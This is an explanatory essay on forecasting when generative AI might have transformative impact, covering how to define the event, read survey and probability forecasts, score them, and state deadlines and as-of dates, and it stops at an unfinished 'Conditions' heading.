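# When generative AI might have transformative impact, and how to state the time frame of a forecast

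## What a timeline forecast for generative AI claims

Generative AI refers to machine-learning systems that produce text, computer code, images or actions. Most attention goes to large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text, and to agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through jobs with many steps. In this field, a "timeline" is a forecast of when such systems will reach a stated level of ability or impact. The most debated level is transformative impact, meaning change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Dates for it, and for milestones treated as stand-ins for it, run from 2027 to beyond 2100. Some of that spread is real disagreement about the technology, but a good part of it arises because forecasters date different events and readers mistake one kind of number for another.

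As of late November 2026, the best models do a great deal of skilled desk work, but unevenly. On a set of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% correctly on all five attempts, according to company figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A related OpenAI model for security work found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But when the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office, none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

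### Three dates inside one timeline

A sentence such as "AI will transform accounting by 2035" can refer to three different years. The capability date is when systems can do the work, the adoption date is when organisations use them for it, and the date of the economic effect is when that effect appears in output, productivity or employment figures.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of existing findings for the research organisation RAND, makes much the same distinctions. Language models wrote most of the text under the direction of the four researchers, who checked it, and it contains no new data. The review covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It notes that computer scientists usually forecast when AI will reach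 a capability, while economists usually forecast the economic effect. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

Even the capability date is hard to pin down. The review defines it as the first time a system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it, so outsiders may hear of it months late. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an account of an investigation by the evaluation group METR, describes unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were already speeding up the company's own research. The date also depends on how the ability is tested. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with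 supporting software that rival developers cannot use and 62.7% in the neutral set-up. Whether a forecast of "90% on this test" came true would have depended on which set-up counted, and few forecasters would have thought to specify that.

People also disagree about how long the gap between capability and economic effect will last. The usual precedent is electricity, which raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch. People who expect a short gap add that a capable enough system could help to install itself by learning an organisation's habits on the job and fixing whatever holds up its use. People who expect a long gap reply that adoption should be measured by how deeply firms reorganise their work around the technology, not by sign-ups,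 and that regulators, liability law and reluctant staff slow that reorganisation however capable the system is.

The main question is whether transformative impact is held up by a lack of thinking, which a better model could supply, or by a lack of permission and physical facilities, which it mostly could not. Today's adoption figures do little to answer this, because the argument for a short gap between capability and impact depends on systems that do not exist yet.

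### Software engineering as an example

The three dates differ even for software, which ought to be the easy case because the product is digital, a computer can check much of the work, and the people who build the models are programmers themselves.

AI capability grew quickly. METR measures it by the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 could handle programming tasks of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 (March 2023) 4 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) 3 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) 12 hours. Models may therefore have reached a programmer's working day in February 2026, but the confidence interval on the 12-hour figure runs from 5 hours to 66, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and left METR with little evidence of its upper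 limit.

The tasks also suit the models, because they are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they rise. The update added longer and more open-ended work. In one exercise models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Ramez Naam argues in his essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. He is arguing a case, but METR's exercise, which tested judgment,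 points the same way.

People adopted generative AI before any of this was clear. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI than without it, but believed it had made them 20% faster. A survey of those developers would have correctly shown that they used AI, but wrongly shown that it sped up their work.

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, The Indian Express reports. METR's estimate of the company's actual progress was much lower. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The two figures do not contradict each other, because one is about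 individual output and the other is about the whole company's progress. But the figure of 12 comes from informal polls and interviews, and the earlier trial is a good reason to be wary of people's estimates of their own speed.

Nobody can yet say when generative AI will have its economic effect. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that the gains researchers measure on single tasks had not appeared in aggregate statistics. They cite a Danish labour-market study that found minimal effects, but its data stop in early 2024, when the best models handled programming tasks of a few minutes, so it is weak evidence about the tools of 2026. What economists call the "productivity J-curve" could also explain why there is no measured gain now but a large one later. Firms first spend years on retraining, new systems and reorganisation, and measured productivity rises afterwards. That may well be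 what is happening, but a technology that never raises productivity would look the same in its early years.

Suppose someone had forecast in 2023 that "AI will be doing software engineering by 2026". That forecast would now be reasonably well supported as a claim about when AI could do the work, partly supported as a claim about when people would adopt it, and unsupported by national statistics as a claim about the economy.

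### Reading a probability forecast

Since nobody knows any of these dates in advance, a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. Let T be the date on which the event happens. The forecast is then a curve,

F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

which gives the probability that the event has happened by date t. The curve can rise or stay level as t moves later, but it cannot fall. Nor does it have to reach 100%. A forecaster who thinks there is a 15% chance that the event never happens has a curve that levels off at 85%.

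Most published forecasts give a few points on this curve. The median is the date when F(t) reaches 50%, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates when it reaches 10% and 90%. The 10% left after the 90th percentile is the chance that the event happens later or never. In a 2016 review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser quoted a survey that asked the most-cited living AI scientists when machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2024 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Reporting only the 2050 date would omit the spread in these answers, which put 40% on the years between 2024 and 2050, another 40% on the next two decades, and 10% on later or never.

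The first of those dates has passed without such a machine. That counts very little against the forecast, which gave 90% to exactly this outcome. It does change the rest of the curve. Given that nothing had happened by 2024, the probability of the event by 2050 becomes

(0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.44,

so the median slips past 2050 even if the forecaster has learned nothing in the meantime except that time has gone by. A median date that drifts a little later each year is therefore no proof of bad forecasting.

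Judging a forecaster requires many forecasts with known outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. A good forecaster must be well calibrated, but calibration is fairly easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

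The Brier score rewards calibration and also the nerve to move away from the average when there is reason to. It is the squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better:

- A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens.
- It scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if the event does not happen.

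A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Because the score squares the error, exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected score. If a forecaster believes the probability is 70% and reports 70%, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% to sound decisive raises it to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. More generally, for a true belief q and a reported forecast p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

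One can score a timeline in the same way, by reading off F(t) at chosen dates and checking each value against what has happened by then. But a forecast with a median of 2050 will not be scored at its median until 2050, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Good calibration on questions that close within a year or so is some evidence of skill, but it does not show that the same person can date an unprecedented event decades ahead.

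### Where the numbers come from

Forecasters mostly use four methods. One is to survey AI researchers for dates or probabilities. In a large 2023 survey, the median date for high-level machine intelligence, roughly machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, was 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. Another method is to pool the estimates of many participants on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which score the estimates once the outcome is known. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but the criteria used there are less demanding than many definitions of AGI.

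Trend models extend a measured series, such as the computing power used in training or benchmark scores, to the level at which the modeller assumes the event will occur. Ajeya Cotra built the best-known one in 2020 from estimates of the human brain's computing power. Its median was around 2050, but modest changes to those estimates can move the date by decades. Scenarios describe a single path in detail. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes one in which AI systems take over AI research. A scenario has no probability unless its authors assign one, and it is most useful for planning and for showing which steps would have to happen.

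Surveys, platforms and trend models have all moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues treat that agreement as strengthening the evidence. It probably does, but by less than the number of methods would suggest, because researchers who answer surveys have seen the trend charts and people on forecasting platforms have read the surveys. Muehlhauser had a similar worry in 2016 about the close agreement between expert opinion and projections of computer hardware, because the projections were famous and may have shaped the opinions. The agreement is also mostly about capability. Few of these methods directly forecast adoption or economic effect, so estimating those dates takes a further step, with less data.

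A forecaster first chooses an event that someone could later check, then states the forecast's start date, deadline and assumptions. The next step is to review older predictions about AI and other technologies, along with forecasts made since 2016, because their errors help show roughly how wide the new range should be. The forecaster then projects capability one, five and ten years ahead, and uses those projections to estimate the economic effect at five and ten years. The forecaster writes the result in a form that others can score and revises it as evidence comes in. The last step is to use both the past record and the projections to judge how much trust the forecast deserves at each distance.

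## Choosing the event to be forecast

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do everything that human workers do. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 when the question was about tasks, and by 2116 when it was about occupations. Wording can therefore move the date by 69 years. By comparison, in the group's 2016 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America differed by 44 years on the date for tasks.

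### The main candidates

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Holden Karnofsky, 2016, for the funder Open Philanthropy) defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky offered this as a rough concept, with no test for deciding whether the transition has happened.

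The event in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model is software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it everywhere that it was profitable to do so. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. At 20% it doubles in just under four, and at 30% in less than three. Because the definition depends on what the software could do if widely used, Cotra's event could happen while measured growth was still 3%. Anyone could check an event defined by actual growth against published statistics, but that event would come later. The growth threshold is also very high. Britain's economy never grew at anything like 20% a year during the industrial revolution, so a technology could match that revolution in its lasting effects without reaching the threshold.

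Other definitions compare machines with workers. AI Impacts uses high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025), a survey run in 2012 and 2013, used the same name for a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The AI Impacts definition is harder to meet because it covers every task and requires machines to be both better and cheaper than workers. Because the two surveys asked about different events, differences between their forecasts don't necessarily mean that experts have changed their minds.

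Definitions of AGI vary in the same way. Sarma and colleagues require only that a system be able to do most economically valuable work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of its expert panel in April and May 2026, requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert date is 2050. Some forecasters instead choose the automation of remote work, meaning any job that a person can do entirely through a computer. This definition also excludes physical work, but it can require a system to match only an ordinary employee, not an excellent one.

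The forecasting platform Metaculus replaces such descriptions with lists of tests. Its "weakly general AI" question requires one system to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition that has since ended;
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
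- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The question about the "first general AI system" has harder criteria. One system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio, and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. The median of about 2033 quoted earlier is for this question. A forecaster who thinks that language models will soon do most office work but that robot hands will lag behind should give a fairly late date, because the system must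 be able to assemble the model car.

Lists like these reduce arguments about meaning, but they go out of date. A question can also stay open long after AI systems could pass each test, because nobody has put a single system through all of them.

Another group of events concerns AI research. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", which could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company, and a "superhuman AI researcher", which could automate the company's research as well. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI research could be automated before most other work, because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because automating it would give a company a large competitive advantage. AI companies also know their own workflows better than anyone else's.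 But the paper reports that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days.

The forecast date for an automated coder is, by itself, weak evidence of when the economy will change. A forecaster who expects the coder to lead quickly to economic change needs to state the steps in between. AI could also change the economy without being general. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the journal report on AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, gives this as one reason published timelines are hard to compare.

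### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run nearly the same survey four times, always with researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 survey, which covered authors from two machine-learning conferences. The 2022 survey went to a random half of authors at the same two conferences, and the 2023 survey covered six venues. The group ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, reports that it drew 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake.

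| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Each respondent supplied three points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. Each date in the table is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. Some publications give 2059 as the HLMI date from the 2022 survey, because AI Impacts later changed its code and data cleaning slightly.

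The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Most of the drop came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The added venues don't seem to explain the drop, because in 2023 researchers from the two original conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's. The latest answers were 21 months old when they were published. They also probably under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies, because Portfolio reports that these companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts samples.

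The full-automation dates are less steady. They moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier within about 14 months. The way the dates were calculated may be part of the reason. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so a fitted curve had to supply their probabilities for later years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. The 2023 median of 2116 depends heavily on those calls because it was 93 years away, far beyond the last year in the question.

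### Why "every task" comes before "every occupation"

The gap is odd because the two events should be nearly the same. The survey defines full automation of labour as the point "when all occupations are fully automatable", and an occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, or can be seen as one very complicated task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but in all four surveys it was forecast to come more than 50 years later.

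AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that some participants received the HLMI question and others the full-automation question, so most of the researchers had no chance to contradict themselves. The 2023 dates rest on 1,714 answers for HLMI and 774 for full automation. Because the survey assigned the questions at random, a difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and something about the questions must account for it.

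Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an earlier version of the journal paper, say that they do not know the cause and list several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents who feared a war or an economic collapse would then give later dates for full automation. A rough calculation suggests that this cannot explain much. The 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so a straight line between them puts it at about 30% in 2037. Full automation had only a 10% chance by 2037. If disruption were the whole explanation, then

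P(no such disruption by 2037) ≈ 0.10 / 0.30 ≈ 1/3.

Respondents would have to think a disaster was twice as likely as not to block automation within 14 years. That is hard to believe, because 68% of them thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones.

Answers about particular jobs are evidence against one possible explanation, that "occupation" makes people think of physical work, where robots lag behind. In 2016 the median forecast was that surgeons' work would be automated in 31 to 46 years, depending on where respondents had studied. For AI researchers, who work at desks, it was 80 to 124 years. The 2023 survey asked people to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77.

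Those answers also show the gap before respondents reached the question about all occupations. The pooled forecast in 2016 was that machines would do every task within 45 years, but that automating AI research, which is a collection of tasks, would take about twice as long or more. Professional pride may explain some of the difference.

Respondents may also have answered as if the question were about adoption, although the survey told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues suspected this after testing their questions on volunteers. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they write that the full-automation estimate requires economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out. But adoption would have to be very slow to explain the whole 69-year gap, since even electricity needed only two to four decades.

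The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation for the later date. Respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then an especially difficult occupation of their own choosing, before they gave a date for full automation. Full automation cannot come before the last of these, so each answer pushes the final date later. People asked the HLMI question never had to think of the hardest case. If this is the main cause, the later date may be the more carefully considered one.

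But the researchers also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it. Extrapolating from that progress gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This third question therefore supports the earlier date, although it is about separate areas of AI, and the extrapolation assumes that the remaining progress will be no harder than the progress so far.

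My best guess is that the two dates differ because of both question order and what the words "task" and "occupation" bring to mind. "Task" suggests something short with a clear end, like an item on a benchmark, while "occupation" suggests years of responsibility for messy work. AI Impacts could test this by giving both groups the same warm-up questions and the same condition about disruption. Until someone does, a forecaster who uses these surveys should quote both dates, because the forecast depends heavily on which one is used.

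### A date, or a quantity at a fixed date

One problem with forecasting HLMI or full automation is that their definitions include the word "every", so the date depends on the hardest remaining task, even if machines took over nearly everything else decades earlier. A forecaster can avoid this by choosing a date and forecasting how much will have changed by then.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did this for office-type work. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 evaluations of how well language models did over 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they will succeed 88–97% of the time on most text-based tasks by 2030. This could happen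 with HLMI still decades away, because the tasks are limited to ones a language model can attempt and success means work of "minimally sufficient quality", while HLMI requires machines to beat people at everything.

Fixed dates also make it easier to compare groups. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey for Anthropic in which over half of the company's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030, compared with only 5% of US workers. Some of that gap is disagreement about AI, but a programmer at an AI company and a nurse are also answering about different jobs. A question about a shared event avoids this problem. For example, 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

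A fixed date does not help if the event combines several outcomes. *Introducing LEAP*, a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. It is unclear how to score the forecast if AI does all of this except cure cancer. A reader also objected that the summary had misreported the panel's answers, which suggests the question was hard to interpret even with the report available.

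### Possible, or in use

AI Impacts calls a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, if it chose to. This definition is useful for forecasting the technology alone because it excludes regulation, cost-cutting and customers' tastes. But nobody outside the laboratory can check whether it could have built a system that it chose not to build.

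A forecast of AI's deployment can be checked against sales, employment and output figures, but it depends on managers, courts and voters as well as on the technology, and this can change the answer almost completely. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a study of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days and can act as independently as a chief executive. Even in that scenario, they expected US labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall only from about 61.9% to 59.3%. They may be underestimating how fast firms would use such systems, but they clearly regard extreme capability and mass withdrawal from work as separate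 events.

A workable compromise is to say the event happens when an independent body publicly reports that a system customers can buy has passed a stated test at a stated cost. The report will come somewhat after the capability first exists, but outsiders can check whether it has happened.

### Generative models alone, or any AI

Anyone forecasting the impact of generative AI must also specify how to judge the forecast if a different kind of system has that impact. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks a different kind will be needed. In September 2026 he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026).

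His main argument is that text carries too little information about the physical world. A small child learns how objects move and what actions lead to mainly by watching and touching, and LeCun thinks that planning depends on such a model of the world. He has also argued that errors build up when a model writes one word-piece after another. If each step has an independent chance e of going irrecoverably wrong, an answer of n steps stays correct with probability

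(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e at one in a thousand, that is 37% after 1,000 steps and about 0.005% after 10,000.

The calculation is right, but its assumptions look wrong for current agents, which can run their code, see that it failed and revise it. The growth METR measured, from 4-minute tasks to 12-hour ones, would be hard to explain if agents couldn't correct their errors. This growth is much weaker evidence against the argument about the physical world, since programming requires little knowledge of that world.

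Other researchers are divided. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an online survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Of these, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to treat LeCun's view as eccentric.

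Even if he is right, language models could still transform the economy, because much paid work does not require human-level intelligence in his sense. And if his own approach succeeds, a forecast limited to generative AI could be judged wrong only because his systems don't count as generative. They learn from video by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next, without generating the pictures themselves. It is safer to define the event to include any AI system, and to estimate separately how likely it is that the system will be built around a generative model.

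### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

If people have not agreed on the event, it can be unclear whether it has happened, as the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 showed. The model scored 99.9% or 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, depending on the supporting software. Earlier that year, no leading model had reached 1%. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test, and Live Science reported in its headline that the company claimed a new AGI era.

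The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, published both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used the 62.7% score to compare models, because the higher score relied on features OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model during a long task. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and Gary Marcus, a researcher and long-standing critic of language models, disputed that it was.

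People disagreed about two things, and one was which score to count. There is a reasonable case for the higher score, since customers buy a model together with its software, and for the lower one, since models should be compared under the same conditions.

The other question was whether any score on these puzzles could show AGI, and no choice of set-up can settle that. The definition used by Sarma and colleagues covers most economically valuable work, and the related GPT-6.2 Astra's failure in Epoch AI's office trial counts against the claim. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a comparison with excellent professionals in every non-physical occupation. In the survey reported by Playtech, AGI meant doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% of the researchers said that it already existed. Someone who had forecast "AGI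 by the end of 2026" could now claim to have been right, and a critic could claim the opposite, even if they agreed on every measurement.

### Rewriting "AI will transform the economy"

"AI will transform the economy" could refer to output, employment or several other things. Output and employment need separate forecasts. A resolution rule, the stated test that decides whether a forecast came true, can make each forecast checkable.

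- **Output.** World GDP, adjusted for inflation, is at least 20% higher in a calendar year than in any earlier year. The World Bank's first published figure for that year decides, and later revisions do not count.
- **Employment.** The annual average US labour-force participation rate for people aged 25 to 54 is at least five percentage points below its 2025 average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' published figures decide. A year does not count if the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, has placed any part of it in one.

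For the output event, each year's output is compared with the previous peak so that a rebound after a disaster cannot trigger it. The event doesn't require AI to be the cause. The world economy has never grown by 20% in a year, and if it does, a dispute about the cause is unlikely to matter much to the forecast.

Cause matters more for employment, because participation can fall for many reasons other than AI. The age limits remove most of the effect of an ageing population, and the recession clause excludes ordinary slumps. But AI could itself cause a recession by putting people out of work, and the rule would then miss the event until the recession ended. A forecaster who worries about this could drop the clause and accept some false alarms. The five-point threshold is deliberately large, about twice the fall across all adults that the economists expected under rapid progress.

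Either event can happen without the other. Output might grow very fast while most people keep working, or AI might displace many workers while growth stays ordinary, so a forecaster may reasonably give the two events very different probabilities. Neither rule has a deadline yet, so nobody can assign it a probability.

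## Stating the time frame

A forecast that world output will one day rise by 20% in a single year can never be shown to be wrong if it has no deadline, because the forecaster can always reply that the jump is still to come. A sceptic's forecast that the jump will never come could be proved wrong at any time, but no date would prove it right.

An undated forecast is also of little use to people with deadlines. Suppose a university is deciding whether to open a five-year translation degree in 2027. It needs to know how likely AI is to take over most translation work by 2032, when the first students would graduate, and by the 2040s, when they would be in mid-career. "AI will replace translators eventually" doesn't help the university decide, because it could be true whether those students have full careers as translators or never find work.

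Leaving out the date can make people seem to disagree when they have the same forecast. An investor might call AI overhyped while an engineer says people underrate it, because the investor is thinking about the next two years and the engineer about the next fifteen. If each wrote down the chance that AI will have automated half of today's office work, both might put it at 3% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2041.

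Dates can also show that a disagreement is real. The statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10–15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The ranges do not overlap, so at most one of them can be right, and it should be clear fairly soon whether Cowen's is.

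A forecaster can give dates without claiming to know when AI will have a transformative impact, by spreading the probability over many years, such as a 10% chance by 2029 and a 90% chance by 2126. Leaving out the dates hides how uncertain the forecaster is. Some people object that nobody knows when AI will transform anything, so naming a year presents a guess as knowledge. That objection is fair when a forecast gives a single year with no probabilities.

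Part of the objection still holds, because a vague event has no exact date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers who climb into it can't say which step took them inside, although they will later agree that they are above it. A resolution rule removes most of this vagueness. Without one, it makes little sense to argue over a difference of months.

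### The deadline and the as-of date

A forecast needs an as-of date, the day on which the forecaster made or last revised it. Readers can use this date to work out what evidence the forecaster could have seen and which year a phrase such as "in five years" refers to. A forecaster who wrote that phrase in 2023 meant 2028, but readers will think it means 2031 if someone repeats it in 2026 without the original date. A calendar deadline such as "by 2028" is safer because it stays the same when someone repeats it later.

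Even careful readers get relative dates wrong. The blogger jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions each year, took a claim by the research organisation Forethought about a century of technological progress in a decade and listed it under 2035. A reader pointed out that Forethought's decade would begin when transformative AI arrived, whenever that was, and jessicata replaced the entry.

Calendar years can be ambiguous too, since "by 2030" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had to assume that a bare year in an old forecast meant the middle of that year. An error of six months matters much more for a forecast about 2027 than for one about 2060. Writing "by 31 December 2030" avoids the ambiguity.

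### Probabilities at several dates

A single probability for a single date leaves most of a forecast unstated. Holden Karnofsky gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The AI Futures Project quotes this forecast, which was close to Lifland's views in 2021. The three figures show that Karnofsky took an early arrival seriously and saw about a one-third chance that transformative AI would arrive after 2100 or never.

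A forecaster who has only a rough idea of the yearly chance can still work out the whole curve. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 someone thinks an event has a 5% chance of happening in any year, provided that it hasn't happened already. The chance that it happens within n years is

F(n) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

This gives 23% by the end of 2031 and 40% by the end of 2036. Adding 5% for each year would give 25% and 50%, which is too high because the event can happen for the first time only once. The median is the value of n at which 0.95ⁿ falls to one half:

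n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 years,

or about the middle of 2040.

A constant yearly chance is useful for checking whether a set of probabilities is consistent, but it rarely describes a technology well. It implies that the event is no closer after ten years of research than it was at the start. Karnofsky's three probabilities imply a yearly chance of about 0.7% until 2036, 2.4% from then until 2060, and 1% for the rest of the century. The rise makes sense if researchers are building towards a threshold. So does the later fall, because if the event hasn't happened by 2060, people probably underestimated some obstacle.

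Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 9% or 1%. The average is 5%, as before. But a decade without the event is much less likely if the true figure is 9%, so after ten such years the forecaster should lean towards 1%. The average chance for the next year then drops to about 3.4%. The median wait, calculated at the start, is almost 19 years instead of 13.5.

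### The chance that it never happens

A median date alone doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks the event is to never happen. Some surveys ask separately whether the event will happen and, if so, when. Readers then have to combine the answers.

The expert median of 2050 for AGI quoted earlier, for example, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform excellent professionals, be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute also asked when the panel would reach that agreement, assuming it did so before 2100, and the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

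If these were all one person's views, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall probability therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 if it rises in a straight line between those years. The statement "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is about seven years too early because it leaves out the condition.

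The calculation is only approximate for the panel as a whole. The expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given it to the other, and experts who doubted that AGI would arrive this century may also have given later dates. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each panellist's two answers before taking the median.

### Conditions

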